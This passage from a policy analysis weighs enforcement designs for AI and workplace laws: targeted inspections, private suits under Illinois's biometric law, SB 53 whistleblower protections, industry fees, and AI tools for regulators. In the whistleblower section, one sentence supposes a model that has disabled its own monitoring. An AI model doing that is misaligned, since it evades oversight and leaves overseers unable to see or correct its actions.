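OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces a year, so their choice of which ones to visit matters a great deal. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA programme that assigned some inspections at random. They found that an inspection led, on average, to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. They then used machine learning to estimate what would have happened if OSHA had chosen its targets differently.

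*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) estimates that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most. Over the decade studied, this would have prevented up to 16,000 more injuries and produced nearly $1 billion in benefits. Inspecting the workplaces with the highest predicted number of injuries would have achieved nearly as much. This method is more practical for most agencies, because predicting injuries requires only past records, while predicting the effect of an inspection requires something like OSHA's random assignment of inspections. The estimates come from past data, and companies might behave differently once they learned how the agency chose its targets.

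Agencies that rely on companies' own reports can also inspect the wrong companies. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* describes how targeting inspections by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully and misses firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately. An AI office that inspected the developers reporting the most incidents would make the same mistake, and would also give every developer a reason to report fewer.

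New York City has no injury rates to use, but it could start with employers that published an audit one year and none the next. These employers evidently believed that the law applied to them, so the agency could ask whether they still use the software. One analyst could compile a list of them in days. Finding good predictors of violations among employers that have never published an audit is harder, and the agency would probably need to review some of them at random to learn what violators have in common.

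Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a general-purpose model that may pose a serious risk, so the office does not have to examine every model equally closely. The quality of the alerts will depend on what the scientists can learn about a model from outside the company that developed it.

### Private lawsuits

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 needs no inspectors because the people affected can sue. It requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans or similar data, and sets damages at $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. Violations are easier to detect than under a hiring-software law, because a worker who presses a finger on a time clock knows the employer has scanned it and usually knows whether anyone asked for a signature.

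*The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that Illinois's biometric privacy law was little used until 2015. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Federal court filings rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020. Legal Newsline (2026) reports 417 new class actions in state and federal courts in 2023 and 427 in 2024, using figures from Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies against such suits. Settlements in 2024 came to more than $206 million.

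These numbers show how much enforcement private lawyers can supply, but not how many companies now ask for consent. Lawyers also choose cases for the money. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, estimated the lawyers' average fee at $11.5 million per class action.

The law's penalties grew out of proportion to the harm because courts counted every scan as a violation. Suppose a worker scans a finger four times a day, 250 days a year. At $1,000 per scan, an employer with a missing form would owe $1 million a year for that worker and $100 million for a workforce of 100. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs in on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* (2026) describes a case in which the employer potentially faced billions of dollars in damages. A small company facing such a sum may settle even if it has a good defence.

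In August 2024 Illinois limited damages to one recovery per person, which would reduce the $100 million in the example to $100,000. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to pending cases. New class actions had already fallen 65 percent, to 150, in 2025, and settlements had fallen to $136.6 million. The amendment probably caused much of the decline, although lawyers told Lexology that other factors contributed (*BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain*, 2025). Pierson's *Illinois' Newly Tamed Biometric Privacy Law Still Has Teeth* reports a new surge of suits despite the limit, including some against Microsoft and Walmart.

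IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, explains that the RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue under it. Private suits would do little to help enforce its rules on safety frameworks and quarterly summaries, since outsiders can't easily identify a violation or point to a personal loss. California does allow private suits over companion chatbots, where a user or parent can often see the harm. Under its 2025 law, people injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Requiring an injury should prevent lawsuits over missing forms, which became common in Illinois.

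### Whistleblowers

In their ordinary work, employees may come across evidence that a developer has broken SB 53. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* explains that the law protects all employees from retaliation if they report violations of the law or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They can report within the company, to the Attorney General or to a federal authority.

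Whistleblower protection is narrower for risks that break no law. According to Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only "covered employees" are protected when they report these risks. These are people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though the institute considers the term's scope ambiguous. For example, an engineer who maintains a data centre might notice that a model has disabled its monitoring. If that breaks no law, the engineer's protection depends on whether a court accepts that maintaining the data centre includes managing safety risks.

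Contractors have even less protection. Early drafts covered them, along with board members and corporate officers, but the legislature removed contractors in a late amendment. Winshell (2025) notes in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Transformer suggests that a good lawyer could argue for including some of them, but that possibility offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to risk a job. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the law for lacking a proper time limit for claims and a proper set of remedies.

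SB 53 protects every employee who reports a violation. But it requires companies to do little beyond keep their own promises and report serious harm, so many of the things that would worry an employee are lawful. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would cover independent contractors as well as employees.

Rewarding whistleblowers might bring in more evidence than only protecting them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in its sample of health-care companies, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. The evidence is only suggestive, because health-care fraud may also be easier for employees to recognise.

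SB 53 offers whistleblowers no financial reward, and its penalties are too low to fund a persuasive one. The federal securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, which is less than a senior AI researcher may earn in a year and small compared with the career risk of reporting. A larger reward would also attract mistaken and opportunistic tips. Checking 50 tips a year at 40 hours each would take more than one full-time lawyer or investigator.

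### Industry fees and shared experts

Fees can pay for enforcement without a yearly fight over the state budget, though they do not reduce the work. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state until it has paid its share of the office's costs, so the office should have little trouble collecting.

The best-known example of such fees is the FDA's, which has charged drug companies for reviews since the early 1990s and used the money to hire reviewers. GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had roughly halved between 1993 and 2001. The fees paid for faster reviews, which the companies also wanted because they could sell drugs sooner. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, gains nothing from a faster investigation of its own incidents and may press to keep the enforcing office small. If five companies fund the whole office,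 it will also hear from them whenever it proposes a larger budget.

Sharing experts reduces the total work. New York and California will receive similar quarterly summaries from mostly the same developers. If each state needs five people to read them and ask follow-up questions, they need ten in total, but one joint team could do the reading for both. State financial regulators already conduct joint examinations of large payments companies so that each state does not have to send its own examiners. Their example shows that states can cooperate on confidential records, though it does not establish that joint examinations find as many problems as separate ones.

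Two states that shared an AI team would need to agree on secrecy and on who pays, and each would still need its own lawyers. If the team misunderstood a model, both states would make the same mistake. The EU accepts a similar risk by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for general-purpose models.

### AI tools for regulators

Agencies can also use AI to do some of the reading. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to identify suspicious filings and possible insider trading, and that EPA has been experimenting with automated selection of facilities to inspect. Karanicolas wrote the report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

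A project in Santa Clara County, California, shows how much clerical work such tools can save. A 2021 state law requires counties to find and strike out racial covenants, clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying homes. The county has more than 24 million deed documents. Surani and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, adapted an open language model to find the clauses and estimated that it saved 86,500 hours of manual work, about what 54 people would do in a year. County staff still reviewed the results before changing any record.

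The task suited a language model because a racial covenant is recognisable from its wording. A model could similarly search 20,000 employers' websites for audit summaries or flag impossible results, such as impact ratios above one. It would be much harder for a model to judge whether a developer's risk assessment is sound, because the important facts may be missing from the document.

Even a fairly accurate tool produces many false alarms when most firms comply. Suppose that 1,000 of the city's 20,000 employers are in violation. A tool that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would produce

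0.9 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 19,000 = 900 + 950 = 1,850 flags

More than half would be wrong. At four hours each, checking them all would take 7,400 hours, the work of about 4.6 people. The five-person agency could just manage that, but it would have no time left to prove the 900 violations.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud, often without any human review. When the agency later re-examined 22,427 of the decisions made by software alone, it found that 93 percent were wrong. People had lost benefits, and some had lost tax refunds and wages, before anyone looked at their cases. Requiring an official to approve each accusation may not be enough. Karanicolas warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful, and an official who has to clear 100 flags in a morning is likely to approve most of them.

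The report also warns of bias and drift, in which a tool becomes less accurate as conditions change. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge concerns about using "black box" predictions to choose workplaces to inspect. A wrong prediction does less damage in that use, because the inspector still has to find a hazard before OSHA can impose a penalty.

An office that oversees frontier developers has a problem because the best AI tools for reading filings come from the companies it regulates. It could hardly send one developer's confidential incident report to a competitor's servers. It could run an open model on its own computers, but it would need staff to maintain and test it. Laws can at least make filings easier for software to read, as the AI Act does by requiring its database of high-risk systems to be machine-readable.

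### Matching designs to duties

The designs support one another. An agency can choose targets from a register, and fixed penalties for missing forms free its lawyers for cases worth publicising. The table gives a judgement of how much each design helps with each duty. Unless otherwise noted, the staff figures are rough minimums for the hypothetical city with 20,000 employers and exclude the people needed to take contested cases to court.

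| Design | Disclosure | Incident reporting | Audits | Least staff still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration before use | Strong: silence is a violation | Weak: identifies only who must report | Strong for missing audits, weak for poor ones | About 2 |
| Duties on upstream companies | Strong: few documents to check | Strong for failures in testing, weak for harm in use | Strong for the product, weak for how customers use it | 1 or 2 for 50 vendors |
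| Automatic measurement and fixed penalties | Strong for late or missing documents | Weak: a concealed incident has no due date | Strong for missed renewals | 1 to track deadlines; nearly 50 for a system like the Acid Rain Program |
| Publicity about violators | Moderate | Moderate, once someone proves concealment | Moderate | 1 or 2 to prove a case or two a year |
| Targeted inspection | Moderate | Weak: may discourage reports | Strong for lapsed audits | 1 analyst, plus inspectors |
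| Private lawsuits | Strong if the person affected can see the omission | Weak until someone suffers harm | Weak: applicants cannot see a bad audit | None in the agency, but judges and court staff |
| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Strong for false statements | Strong | Moderate | 1 or 2 for 50 tips a year |
| Industry fees and shared experts | Moderate | Strong: specialists can question reports | Strong: specialists can repeat tests | 5 specialists for two states |
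| AI tools for regulators | Strong for finding missing documents | Moderate: can sort reports, but not supply missing facts | Moderate: can find arithmetic errors | About 5 to check the flags |
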